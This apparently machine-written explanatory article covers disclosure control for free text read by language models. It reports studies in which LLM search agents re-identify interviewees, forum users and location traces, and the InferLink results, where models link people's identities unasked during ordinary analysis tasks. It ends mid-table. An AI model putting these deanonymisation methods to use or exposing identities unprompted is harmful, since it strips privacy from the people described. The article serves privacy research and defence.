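# Statistical disclosure control for free text read by language models

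## What is statistical disclosure control, and why apply it to free text?

Statistical disclosure control (SDC) is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to publish data while keeping information about individuals confidential. Agencies need these methods because their duty to give the public statistics that are as detailed as possible conflicts with their duty to protect the people who supplied the answers. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual by academic specialists and staff of several European agencies, describes the aim as publishing as much as an agency can while keeping the chance of a disclosure below a limit that it has set. An agency can eliminate the risk only by publishing nothing.

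Agencies' duty to protect people's identities is partly legal. *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (Office for National Statistics (ONS), 2023) explains that United Kingdom law protects information if it states a person's identity, or if someone can deduce the identity from it, either alone or combined with other published information. Deduction from combined sources is the hardest to prevent, because an agency does not control what others publish. Agencies also have a practical motive, since people who doubt an agency's protection may refuse to take part in its next survey, as the World Bank's practice guide, *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, warns.

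The field has no founding paper. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) traces it to practical problems that agency staff solved as they met them. *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice* (Lin and Slavković, 2026) reports that before the 1960s American agencies relied on rules of thumb about which tables to print, and that these worked largely because few outsiders could obtain or process the data. Computers brought more systematic methods from the 1960s onwards. Artificial data came later, followed in the mid-2000s by differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an agency publishes. In Lin and Slavković's history, protections repeatedly depended on the limits of their period's computing and data, and weakened when those limits disappeared.

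From the 1980s, cheap computing also let researchers process individual records themselves, and they wanted more than printed totals. Agencies responded by releasing microdata, which are files with one record per person. Most of the ideas that matter for free text come from the effort to make these files safe.

### Six records without names

Suppose that a health survey in a rural district produces the following records. The people and the towns are invented.

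| Row | Sex | Age | Town | Occupation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 58 | Aldery | Vet | Depression |
| 2 | F | 34 | Aldery | Teacher | Asthma |
| 3 | F | 34 | Aldery | Teacher | Migraine |
| 4 | M | 41 | Brackwell | Bus driver | Diabetes |
| 5 | M | 41 | Brackwell | Bus driver | Diabetes |
| 6 | M | 60 | Aldery | Farmer | Back injury |

The agency has deleted the names, street addresses and phone numbers, which are direct identifiers because each points to one person. Sex, age, town and occupation remain. These are indirect identifiers, or quasi-identifiers, which many people share but which can single someone out in combination. The last column holds the confidential information, which is the reason for the survey.

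If Aldery has only one female vet aged 58, anyone who knows her can tell that row 1 is hers and read her diagnosis. Learning which person a record belongs to is called identity disclosure. Agencies plan against a hypothetical intruder, meaning anyone who tries to learn about individuals from released data, such as a neighbour, a journalist or an insurer.

The best-known real case comes from Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002). The agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees believed its medical records on about 135,000 employees and their families were anonymous, so it gave them to researchers and sold them to industry. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the governor, William Weld, lived, for twenty dollars. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his postal code. The medical records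 also included birth date, sex and postal code, so his record was identifiable. From 1990 census figures, Sweeney calculated that these three details probably made 87% of Americans unique. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 63 to 87%.

Sweeney's remedy was a condition called k-anonymity. A file satisfies it when every combination of indirect identifiers in it appears in at least k records, so that each record matches at least k − 1 others on those identifiers. With k = 2, the invented table fails. Rows 2 and 3 match, as do rows 4 and 5, but the vet and the farmer match no one. The agency could blank the sex in both unmatched rows, replace both ages with "55–64" and enter "works with animals" as the occupation. An intruder looking for the vet would then find two candidates and, going by those columns alone, would have at best an even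 chance of picking the right one. Real releases tend to use a larger k. The British standard for health data sets it at 5, as Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *RAT-Bench*, a test of tools for anonymising text.

Even with k-anonymity, released data can reveal a fact about a known person, which is called attribute disclosure. The bus drivers' rows match, so nobody can tell which driver is which, but both have diabetes. Someone who knows that a particular 41-year-old driver from Brackwell took part in the survey therefore learns that he has diabetes without identifying his row. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer make the same point with salaries. If everyone in a matching group earns about the same, anyone who knows that a person is in the group learns roughly what that person earns.

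Inferential disclosure means guessing a fact about a person with higher confidence because of the released data, without finding the fact recorded there. Suppose the full survey had ten thousand rows and showed that diabetes was twice as common among bus drivers as among teachers. An insurer could then raise its estimate of the diabetes risk for a driver who never answered the survey. Agencies mostly accept inferential disclosure, and Hundepool and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that people use statistics to draw such inferences, so banning them would end publication. The second is that group patterns often predict individual members poorly. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer reject the distinction between attribute and inferential disclosure because both always carry some chance of error.

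### How agencies protect a file

Suppression withholds a value, as when the agency blanks the vet's sex. Generalisation, or recoding, replaces a value with a broader one. Perturbation alters values by a controlled amount so that an intruder cannot rely on a match. Swapping, a variant of perturbation, exchanges details, usually locations, between similar records. Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model generates to reproduce chosen patterns in the real ones. Restricted access keeps more detail but limits who may see it, through contracts or supervised laboratories.

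Agencies combine these methods. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, the ONS looked for households that were rare or unique on certain characteristics and swapped their locations with those of similar households, nearly always within the same local authority district. It swapped between 7 and 10% of households. The ONS then added small errors to the published counts, changing about 14% of the cells in a typical table. It does not disclose which characteristics it used to identify risky households, because an intruder could use that knowledge to undo the protection. These measures make the data somewhat less useful, so agencies compare the options on a risk-utility map, which plots the remaining risk against the remaining usefulness.

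Each step so far has depended on the data being in a table, where the agency knows which columns an outsider might recognise, what values each column can take, and roughly how many people in the country share a given combination of values.

### The same person in prose

Imagine now that the vet in row 1 also gave an interview, and that the interviewer took out every name before publishing it. One passage reads:

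> I took the practice on from Dad the winter the river came through the surgery. I've done thirty years of calvings since then, most of them on my own. After they shut the cattle market I was that tired I'd sit in the van outside and not go in. The doctor put me on tablets in the spring. I still do the Thursday clinic, but I've told them I'm done with lambing.

None of the values in row 1 appears explicitly here, but a reader can infer most of them, and only the speaker's sex is unclear. The speaker is plainly a vet, probably in their fifties or sixties, in a farming town with a river and a market that closed. The symptoms and the tablets suggest depression.

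An agency official would have no clear way to make this passage 2-anonymous. Sweeney's definition applies to a table with a finite set of columns, which prose lacks, and it explicitly assumes that the data holder can tell which columns also appear in outside sources. *C-sanitized* (2014), an early attempt to define privacy for documents, starts from the problem that nobody can list the identifying attributes of a plain text in advance, and any combination of its terms may identify the person. Pilán and colleagues likewise treat the possible types of indirect identifier as unbounded, with examples ranging from places a person has visited to the number of criminal convictions.

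Generalising is also harder in free text. An age of 58 can be replaced with a standard age band, but a detail like the winter the river came through the surgery has no standard replacement. "A flood" or "a difficult start" might do, and each loses different information.

Free text also makes it harder to count the people who fit a description. A census can supply the number of 58-year-old female vets in Aldery, but no register lists people whose premises flooded in the year they took over from a parent, so no one can look up how many people fit the passage. The facts themselves may well be public, scattered across a local newspaper, a practice's website and a father's obituary.

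Prose also contains information that the table did not. Events place a person in time and place much more precisely than an age band does. Context links the flood, the succession and the market's closure to one person. Style gives clues too, since "that tired" is a regional way of saying "so tired". Pilán and colleagues point out that hiding an author's style is a different task from hiding the people a document describes, and researchers use different methods for it. An interview may require both, and it may also expose third parties, such as the father here.

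The agency could also blur the age in the table without changing the diagnosis, because the identifying and confidential information were in separate columns. The sentence about the van contains both kinds of information. It helps identify the speaker, and it is what a researcher studying depression among rural vets would want to read.

### Masking names and dates

The usual way of cleaning text is named-entity masking. A program trained on labelled examples marks each word or phrase that belongs to a set category, such as person, place, organisation or date, and the tool replaces it with asterisks or a label. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this marking technique a cornerstone of the field, and it is often the first pass in a longer process. Many tools, including Microsoft's Presidio, add hand-written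 rules and pattern matching for items with a regular form, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

American health privacy rules fit the approach well. They list 18 types of identifying detail, and a hospital that removes these from its records meets the legal standard. Pilán and colleagues call this de-identification. Like European law, they reserve "anonymisation" for the removal of anything that could identify a person, alone or in combination.

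A masking tool would find very little in the vet's interview. It might remove "Thursday", and perhaps the seasons, but it would leave the flood, the father and the cattle market. It would therefore remove a harmless detail and keep the ones that could help identify the vet. Pilán and colleagues found that both errors are common. Their annotators went through 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and decided which personal details had to be removed to conceal the person. Many of the dates, places and similar items that masking tools routinely remove could have stayed without noticeably affecting the risk of identification. Category-based tools also miss mentions of someone's appearance, profession or political opinions. Krčo and colleagues distinguish between identifiers in standard form, identifiers in unusual spellings or wordings, and identifiers that a text only implies.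 Most of the tools they tested did little about implied identifiers, and nearly everything in the vet's passage is implied.

### The language model as a reader

People have always been able to read in this way. Half of Aldery would recognise the vet at once. She was protected because most strangers lacked the local knowledge, and few who could have acquired it would have spent the time.

A capable language model already has much of this knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complained of always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, concluded that the commenter lived in Melbourne, because the hook turn is a manoeuvre particularly associated with that city's traffic. The comment contains no name, place or date, so a masking tool would have left it unchanged.

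A language model can now look up what it does not know by acting as a search agent, which issues web searches and reasons over the results. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how such agents find, interpret and combine fragments about a person from separate platforms. The missing register therefore protects the vet less, because an agent can look for the scattered records as it needs them. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), researchers ran a search agent on 1,250 interview transcripts from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. For 53 of them, they obtained verifiable evidence that pointed to a specific person or a small group.

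A different problem, memorisation, dominates research on privacy and language models. Models sometimes store passages of their training data and reproduce them later. If a developer had trained a model on the vet's interview, the model might reproduce it for a stranger. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that 92% of the papers it counted were about memorisation or cryptographic protection of chats. Guessing attributes from text, gathering dispersed public facts and leaks through agents combined made up less than 8%.

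Memorisation and reading differ in who can reduce the risk. Staab and colleagues observe that memorisation can only expose what was in the training data. A developer can reduce it, for instance by removing duplicate passages before training. The risk from reading applies to any text someone gives a model, including text written after the model was trained. The publisher of an interview can't control which models people will use on it, now or later, but can control its wording and who receives it.

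For decades, statistical agencies have released files that they cannot take back, so they must judge beforehand what an unknown reader might do with them. To limit the risk, they count the people who match a record, consider how an intruder might identify someone, alter the data, weigh the protection gained against the information lost, and restrict access to some files. How much of that practice still works when the file is an interview, a forum post, a doctor's note or a chat log, and the reader is a language model?

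## What can a language model learn from text whose names have been removed?

A language model can guess a writer's traits, such as age or city (attribute inference). It can also help an intruder identify the writer (identity disclosure). People disagree about whether a correct guess at a trait counts as disclosure.

### Guessing a writer's traits

Later work builds on an experiment by Staab and colleagues. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and used only comments from 381 communities where people were likely to reveal something personal. The researchers read each profile and labeled it with what they could tell about eight traits, using a search engine for the harder ones. They then gave the comments to nine language models to guess the same traits. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses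 matched 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as a human reader and took 1/240 of the time.

The researchers could not ask the writers about their traits, so they used their own judgments from reading the profiles as the correct answers. They scored only the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of, about two of the eight traits per profile. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about traits that such a reader could identify. The rate for a randomly chosen trait of a randomly chosen Reddit user would be lower.

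Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial masking tool that blanked places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the traits the tool covered, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points where the writer had more or less stated the answer, but by only 8 points on the few labels the human readers had found hardest.

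The researchers kept the Reddit profiles private, so nobody else could repeat the test on them. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) offers a substitute, SynthPAI, made up of 7,823 comments that language models wrote to one another while playing 300 invented people. Tests on it led to the same broad conclusions as tests on real comments. However, *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that the invented users post less often than real ones and write much shorter comments. Published results also lag behind current models. *GraphProfiler* (September 2026), a profiling method, reports its SynthPAI results on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to stay comparable with earlier work.

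In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The users also reported their age, gender and country, which gave the researchers true answers to check guesses against. The researchers first deleted every message that a language model had flagged as an explicit statement about the user's demographics. They then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, guess the three traits from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses by F1, which penalises both wrong and missed labels and equals 1 for a perfect result.

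| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The filter may partly explain the score for country. It looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so a mention of a town could pass it. A user who writes in Portuguese is also easy to place in Brazil. The errors followed stereotypes, so the users exposed were those who fit them. Llama associated technical questions with men and classified only half of the 360 women correctly. It placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

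Zaman and Garimella allow that a stronger proprietary model might recover more. In a small pilot with such a model, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki and Tahara (2026) asked 15 ChatGPT users to have GPT-5.2 profile them from their own past chats. The users rated 72% of its inferences 5 or 6 out of 6 for correctness. This does not settle the question, because the chats still contained what the users had said about themselves, and people readily agree with flattering descriptions of their personality.

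Wording alone carries some information about identity, even in transcribed speech. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if two sets of passages came from the same person, using podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 speakers. With the threshold set so that false matches and missed matches were equally common, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B erred on 25 to 29% of pairs from different episodes, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were somewhat better than chance at judging whether two speakers were the same sex, and hardly better than chance on age. Cutting the passages from about 200 words to 50 reduced performance most for the best models.

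An intruder who wants to name someone needs a method that rarely gives the wrong name, which an average error rate does not measure. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues allowed only 1% false matches, one model found more than twice as many true pairs as another with almost the same average error.

### Naming scientists in an interview file

A list of traits usually fits many people. To find the name, an intruder needs an outside source that mentions the same person. Scientists are unusually easy to find in such sources because they publish under their own names.

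In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some details redacted. In 125 of them, scientists described a recent project from first idea to final output. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the transcripts that discussed published work, which left 24. A search agent then looked for the publication behind each one and rated its own confidence, giving seven transcripts the highest rating. Li compared the methods, timelines, results and teams in these seven with those in the publications, and accepted six matches. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

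Li linked six transcripts to publications rather than directly to individuals. If the publication was a thesis, its single author had to be the interviewee, but a paper with several authors only showed that the interviewee was one of them. Li reported the matches to Anthropic the day after the release. The company answered that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts and called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

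Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried a different agent on the same file. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers checked the 11 names by hand, judged nine to be right, and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the academic's public profile. The agent's precision, the share of an intruder's answers that are correct, was therefore 82%.

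In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also confirmed the identities of six scientists in this file. All three teams kept the names secret, so nobody can tell how much their lists overlap. There is also no public list of the correct identities, so every match rests on a researcher's judgement that the details agree too closely for coincidence.

### Matching accounts on different sites

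Lermen and colleagues needed to be able to check an agent's answers, so they chose 338 people who had not hidden their identities. All were users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and their profiles linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and account handles, and gave a search agent a summary of what remained. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, for a recall (the share of findable people whom an intruder correctly identifies) of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision (the share of names given that were correct) of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

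People who publicly link their accounts have little reason to watch what they write, and Lermen and colleagues say that their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. Subject matter also made a difference: on Reddit, the same approach identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who posted in a software careers forum, many of whom wrote about generic technical topics. *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that results like these don't show how much the web search itself contributes.

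An intruder may instead start from a known person and look for that person's anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, using language models to summarise, shortlist and compare. When they required 99% of the method's matches to be correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. A matching technique from before language models, adapted to the same data, found 0.1%. Larger candidate pools gave people only modest protection. When 90% of matches had to be correct, the method found 68% of the accounts with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000.

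For Reddit, the researchers had too few linked accounts, so they split each user's history in two and tested whether the method could rejoin the halves. In one version, they separated a user's comments in the main film community from those in smaller ones. At 90% precision, the method rejoined 8.5% of users. The rate rose sharply with the amount users had written, from 3.1% for those who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In another version, with a one-year gap between the halves, the method rejoined about a third of users at 99% precision. A person who keeps a separate secret account may leave fewer common traces than these users, who had no reason to write differently in each half.

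### Old datasets and harmless tasks

Ko and colleagues revisited two famous releases, the first of which was a file of film ratings that Netflix published without names. In 2008, researchers had shown that they could single out a subscriber in this file from a few known ratings. Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 subscribers at random, took a few ratings from one of them, slightly altered some of the star ratings and dates, and asked a model which record they came from. The right record was always among the 1,000, so the answers could be scored exactly.

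Given two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method, or 60.2% when that method tolerated larger errors in the dates. Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time. With eight ratings, all of them exceeded 97%. Specialists had to design and tune the 2008 method for this one dataset, whereas the models worked from a general instruction in plain language.

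The other release was a set of web searches that the internet company AOL published in 2006. Ko and colleagues picked 40 search histories in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests recurred. A search agent proposed names for some of them, and the researchers confirmed ten of the names with public evidence.

The InferLink test measures whether a model links people without being asked to. Each case is a pair of small invented tables, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. In the harmless version, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70 to 80% of these cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25%. When the user asked outright for a match, GPT-5's rate rose to between 80 and 90%.

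A model could thus reveal someone's identity to an analyst who wasn't trying to learn it. InferLink may overstate how often that would happen with interviews or notes, because every task requires the model to use both of its ten-row tables. An instruction to protect privacy cut accidental linking to 7% or less in all three models that Ko and colleagues tested, but it also made the models somewhat worse at answering the business question.

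### Naming people from their movements

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), who work in statistical disclosure control, tested whether search agents could identify people from a kind of microdata that their field knows well. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland without checking how visible these people were online, and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each volunteer's real home and workplace. The agents received only coordinates and times, and could consult public websites and registers. An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. The researchers could check every answer because the volunteers had given their real names.

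The agents named 19 people and were right about 18. Three different rates follow from those 18 successes:

- 94.7% of the names that the agents gave were correct.
- The agents found 72% of the 25 volunteers whom the researchers themselves judged identifiable from public sources.
- They found 41.9% of all 43 volunteers.

The last figure is the re-identification rate for the group. Thees and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate for the population, because the sample was small and not random, and the agents relied on Swiss registers. A coordinate is also more useful for searching than most sentences in an interview. Their broader argument still applies to text. Agencies have long treated a file as anonymous in practice if identifying someone would take unreasonable effort, and here it cost a few dollars and required no human attention.

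### From selected cases to a whole file

Most of these researchers looked where they expected to succeed. That is a sensible way to show that an attack is possible, but the resulting percentage describes the people they chose. The same successes look very different when divided by everyone in the collection:

| Test | Cases chosen | Linked correctly | Share of the wider collection |
|---|---|---|---|
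| Li | 24 transcripts about published work | 6 (25%) | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 transcripts about past research | 9 (27%) | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL histories with recurring details | 10 (25%) | Under 0.01% of the histories released |

Li chose transcripts because they mentioned published work, and that work also made a match possible. A scientist who described an unpublished project would probably have been harder to find, as would most of the 1,000 interviewees in the file's general workforce group. The 25% rate therefore cannot be applied to them. The 4.8% figure is a minimum for all 125 scientists, because it assumes that none of the 101 whom Li never tried to identify could be identified. A publisher who wants the real rate has to test everyone or a random sample. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* covered all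 1,250 interviews and found 53 cases, or 4.2%, although some only narrowed the interviewee down to a small group.

The re-identification rate also depends on whether it is calculated per conversation or per person. Ko and colleagues also examined 1,916 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group. They selected 30 that looked sensitive, masked the names, and gave them to a search agent, which correctly named one person. That is one success in 1,916 conversations, but at least one in 12 people, since at most 12 people wrote them.

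Precision changes with selection too. In most of their tests, Lermen and colleagues searched only for people who were certain to be among the candidates. A real intruder often looks for someone who isn't there, and each such search is a chance to accuse a stranger. They express the effect in a formula, given here with simpler letters:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches in which the person is among the candidates. When the person is present, R is how often the method gives the right name and W is how often it gives a wrong one. F is how often it names somebody when the person is absent. Suppose R is 50% and W and F are both 5%. Then 91% of the names the method gives are right if the person is always present, but only 9% are right if the person is present in one search in a hundred.

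An intruder can compensate by answering only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one search in 10,000 had a match, one version of their method would still find 9% of the Reddit users who had one, at 90% precision. This is their least secure figure, because the formula requires F to be about one in a million, and they measured F on 5,000 users, too few to detect a rate that low.

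A file's re-identification rate can also rise after release. Some of the interviewed scientists described papers still under review, and Li expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as those papers are published.

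## Does an inference about the writer count as a disclosure?

GPT-4 inferred that a Reddit user was in Melbourne by combining something the user had written with background information about the city's traffic, rather than by finding the city in a record. Statisticians have argued since the 1970s about whether such inferences count as disclosures, and most agencies have decided they do not. If that decision applied to text, a publisher could ignore much of the evidence on attribute inference and ask only whether an intruder can identify anyone.

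### Dalenius's criterion

In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a very strict definition of disclosure, which the U.S. Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprinted. By this definition, published statistics disclose a fact about a person whenever they let someone determine it more accurately than they otherwise could, even if the person didn't take part in the survey or the survey didn't ask about the fact. The definition therefore covers the insurer's guess about a bus driver who never answered the invented health survey.

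The committee adopted the definition to describe risk and warned against using it as a rule. An agency that allowed no disclosure in this sense would have to stop a large share of its releases.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved the stronger result that, under fairly mild conditions, no useful release can meet the criterion, however the agency alters the data. In their example, a woman's exact height is treated as a secret. A database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an intruder has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but combined with the published average it gives her height, even if the database contains no data about her.

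The general proof replaces the remark with a coded message. A useful release tells people something that they could not have guessed, and anything unguessable can serve as an encryption key. Someone who knows the raw data could use that key to encrypt a secret about a person, and give the result to an intruder. Without the release, the intruder has a string of random-looking digits. With it, the intruder can decode them. Adding noise to the statistics does not prevent this, because error-correcting methods can recover the same key from approximate figures. In the simplest case, access to the release raises the intruder's chance of success by at least

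1 − (γ + μ + ε + 1/2^ℓ)

Here γ is the chance that the data contain no secret of the chosen length, and μ is the best chance of finding one from the release without the coded message. ε is how far the key is from perfectly random, and ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. When all four terms are small, the gain is close to 1.

Nobody is likely to receive such a message, and Dwork and Naor call their intruder "arguably contrived". They take the proof to show that any account of disclosure has to include what the intruder already knows from other sources.

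### A smoker outside the study

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives a more ordinary example. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of a smoker called Mary. The study has harmed her, but her premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in it. It has also helped her by prompting her to join a programme to stop smoking. An agency could prevent the harm only by withholding the finding.

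Dwork therefore proposes promising only that any result will be about equally likely with or without one person's data. Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how much the probability can differ. Mary may still be harmed by what the researchers discover, but having answered their questions adds very little to her risk.

Agencies had reached a similar position for practical reasons. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) defines inferential disclosure almost exactly as Dalenius had defined disclosure as a whole. According to the report, agencies generally disregard inferential disclosure because statistics exist to support inference and because group patterns often predict individuals poorly. Hundepool and colleagues give the same two reasons three decades later.

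In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) used the smoking example to defend the US Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy for the 2020 census. The ten signatories, who included Dwork and Naor, were answering a working paper in which Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions seemed as accurate with the newly protected data as with 2010 census data, so Kenny's team concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

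Bun and colleagues replied that the system had worked as intended. It had protected individual answers while preserving a relationship between surname, place and ethnicity, which is a fact about the population. They wrote that to call the prediction a privacy violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack". The prediction for a woman may change if she moves across the country or changes her surname, so in their view it is not about her as an individual.

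### When a guess is nearly certain

A person may not care how an insurer reached its conclusion about her health. If the guess is almost certainly right, she has lost as much as if someone had read her file. Some defenders of inference accept that accuracy matters. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and two colleagues, who all signed the 2021 letter, imagine an intruder who correctly guesses the sickle cell status of 99.999% of the people in a database. They write that most people would find this incompatible with any reasonable notion of privacy.

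Better prediction also undermines one of the agencies' two reasons, because group patterns that predict individuals poorly with one method may predict them well with another. Lin and Slavković warn that AI makes it possible to draw inferences on a large scale from published totals. They describe privacy risk in terms of what an intruder knows after seeing a release, and they make no exception for statistical inference.

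This is a strong reason not to ignore inference altogether. However, guesses can have a high success rate even if the released data did not make them possible. If a condition is rare enough, someone who guesses that nobody has it will almost always be right.

The Census Bureau faced this problem when it tested its older protection methods. It reconstructed individual records from published tables, linked them to named people, and inferred each person's race and ethnicity. With perfect information for the linking, its precision was 75% and its recall 64%. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) compares this with a much cruder method. In 2022, Francis had assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their census block, the smallest area in the tables. His precision was also 75%, and his recall was 98%. This worked because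 many blocks are fairly uniform, and it relied on each block's majority, which the Bureau had been willing to publish.

The Bureau's researchers later agreed that correct guesses about people in a block's majority should not count as privacy violations. They ran a new attack and reported separately on minorities. With publicly available data for the linking, they reached 95% precision for one group, people with an unusual age and sex for their block whose records they could reconstruct from the tables in only one way. The attack's recall was 0.3%, or about 908,000 people. Francis and Wagner accept this as a real weakness because the precision is well above that of a statistical guess. They say that nobody has shown the same for the original attack, which led the Bureau to redesign its system.

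### What the writer supplies

The 2021 letter describes a 40-year-old Mr S. Someone tells us that he smokes, and we conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. The link between smoking and cancer came from medical research, but we learned that Mr S. smokes from someone else. When the release is a published text, by contrast, it contains the personal fact itself.

A model could associate hook turns with Melbourne even if the commenter had written nothing, but only the comment reveals that this person keeps waiting for one. Without the comment, nobody could have guessed that the commenter was in Melbourne, whereas Mary's premiums would have risen even without her data. Dwork's test compares the results with and without a person's data, and by that test the guess is a consequence of what the commenter wrote. The smoking defence therefore applies to the general association between hook turns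 and Melbourne, but not to publishing the clue in the comment.

One could reply that the commenter chose to post the comment. This argument has some force for a public forum, though people may not realise that a phrase is specific to their area. It has less force for an interview, where a researcher decides which passages to print, and least for a doctor's note, which the patient did not write.

Some guesses from text resemble the smoking example. If a hundred published interviews showed that rural vets who work alone are often depressed, readers might suspect depression in a vet who was never interviewed. Removing the invented vet's transcript would hardly change that suspicion. But her transcript also mentions the evenings in the van and the tablets in the spring, which are evidence about her in particular. The publisher can reword or cut those details, whereas no change to Mary's record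 would have altered the finding about smoking.

### Anonymous documents and chat logs

A guess may depend on a person's own words without being about anyone the reader can identify. British data protection law treats identifiability as decisive. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that an inference is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. It gives the example of a house bought for £500,000. Purchase prices are public, and if they correlate strongly with income, a third party may infer that the owner earns around £100,000 a year. That figure is personal data about the owner even if it is wrong.

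In 1994 the American committee used the correlation between house prices and incomes as an example of an inference that agencies need not worry about. This is compatible with the ICO's position, because the committee was considering whether an agency may publish the correlation, while the ICO was considering the status of a conclusion that someone draws from it about a particular homeowner.

The ICO is more permissive about what it calls educated guesses. In its view, the mere possibility of guessing a person's identity is not a data protection risk, and even a correct guess does not mean that personal data have been disclosed. Its example is a bike-sharing service that publishes the approximate distance each bike has travelled. Someone who knows a keen cyclist might guess which bike that person used, but many bikes have similar totals, so the guess remains very uncertain. This exemption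 covers guesses about whom a record belongs to, not guesses about the traits of someone whose identity is already known. The ICO put the guidance under review after a new data law passed in June 2025, so its wording may change.

Suppose a model reads the vet's interview and correctly guesses that the speaker is a woman in her late fifties with depression. A stranger can't link the depression to a particular person, but the guessed sex and age reduce the number of people the speaker could be. Attribute inference from an anonymous document is dangerous mainly because it can lead to identity disclosure in this way. A neighbour who remembers the flood can identify the speaker without those guesses, so for that neighbour the guess about depression is immediately about someone they know. The ICO similarly says that the same information can be personal data when one organisation holds it and anonymous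 when another does.

The holder of a chat log, like the neighbour, usually knows who the writer is. A company that runs a chatbot may have an email address and payment details for each account. If its model infers from a month of questions that a user is pregnant, the company has learned something about a customer it can already identify. Masking names in the messages does not prevent this while the log remains linked to the account. Wrong guesses can also do harm if the company acts on them, and in Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories the errors followed stereotypes. If the company published the messages without the account details, an outside reader, like the stranger with the interview, would not know who wrote them.

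Forum accounts under invented names fall in between. The ICO considers that a person can be identifiable without being named if the information might affect them. Someone who infers that an account's owner is in debt can send that account a fraudulent loan offer without learning who the owner is.

### Subtracting what anyone could have guessed

Some of a model's accuracy may have nothing to do with the text, even when its guess concerns a known person. Imagine a forum with 1,000 users, of whom 700 are men. A model reads everyone's posts and guesses their sex, with these results:

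| Method | Men identified correctly | Women identified correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
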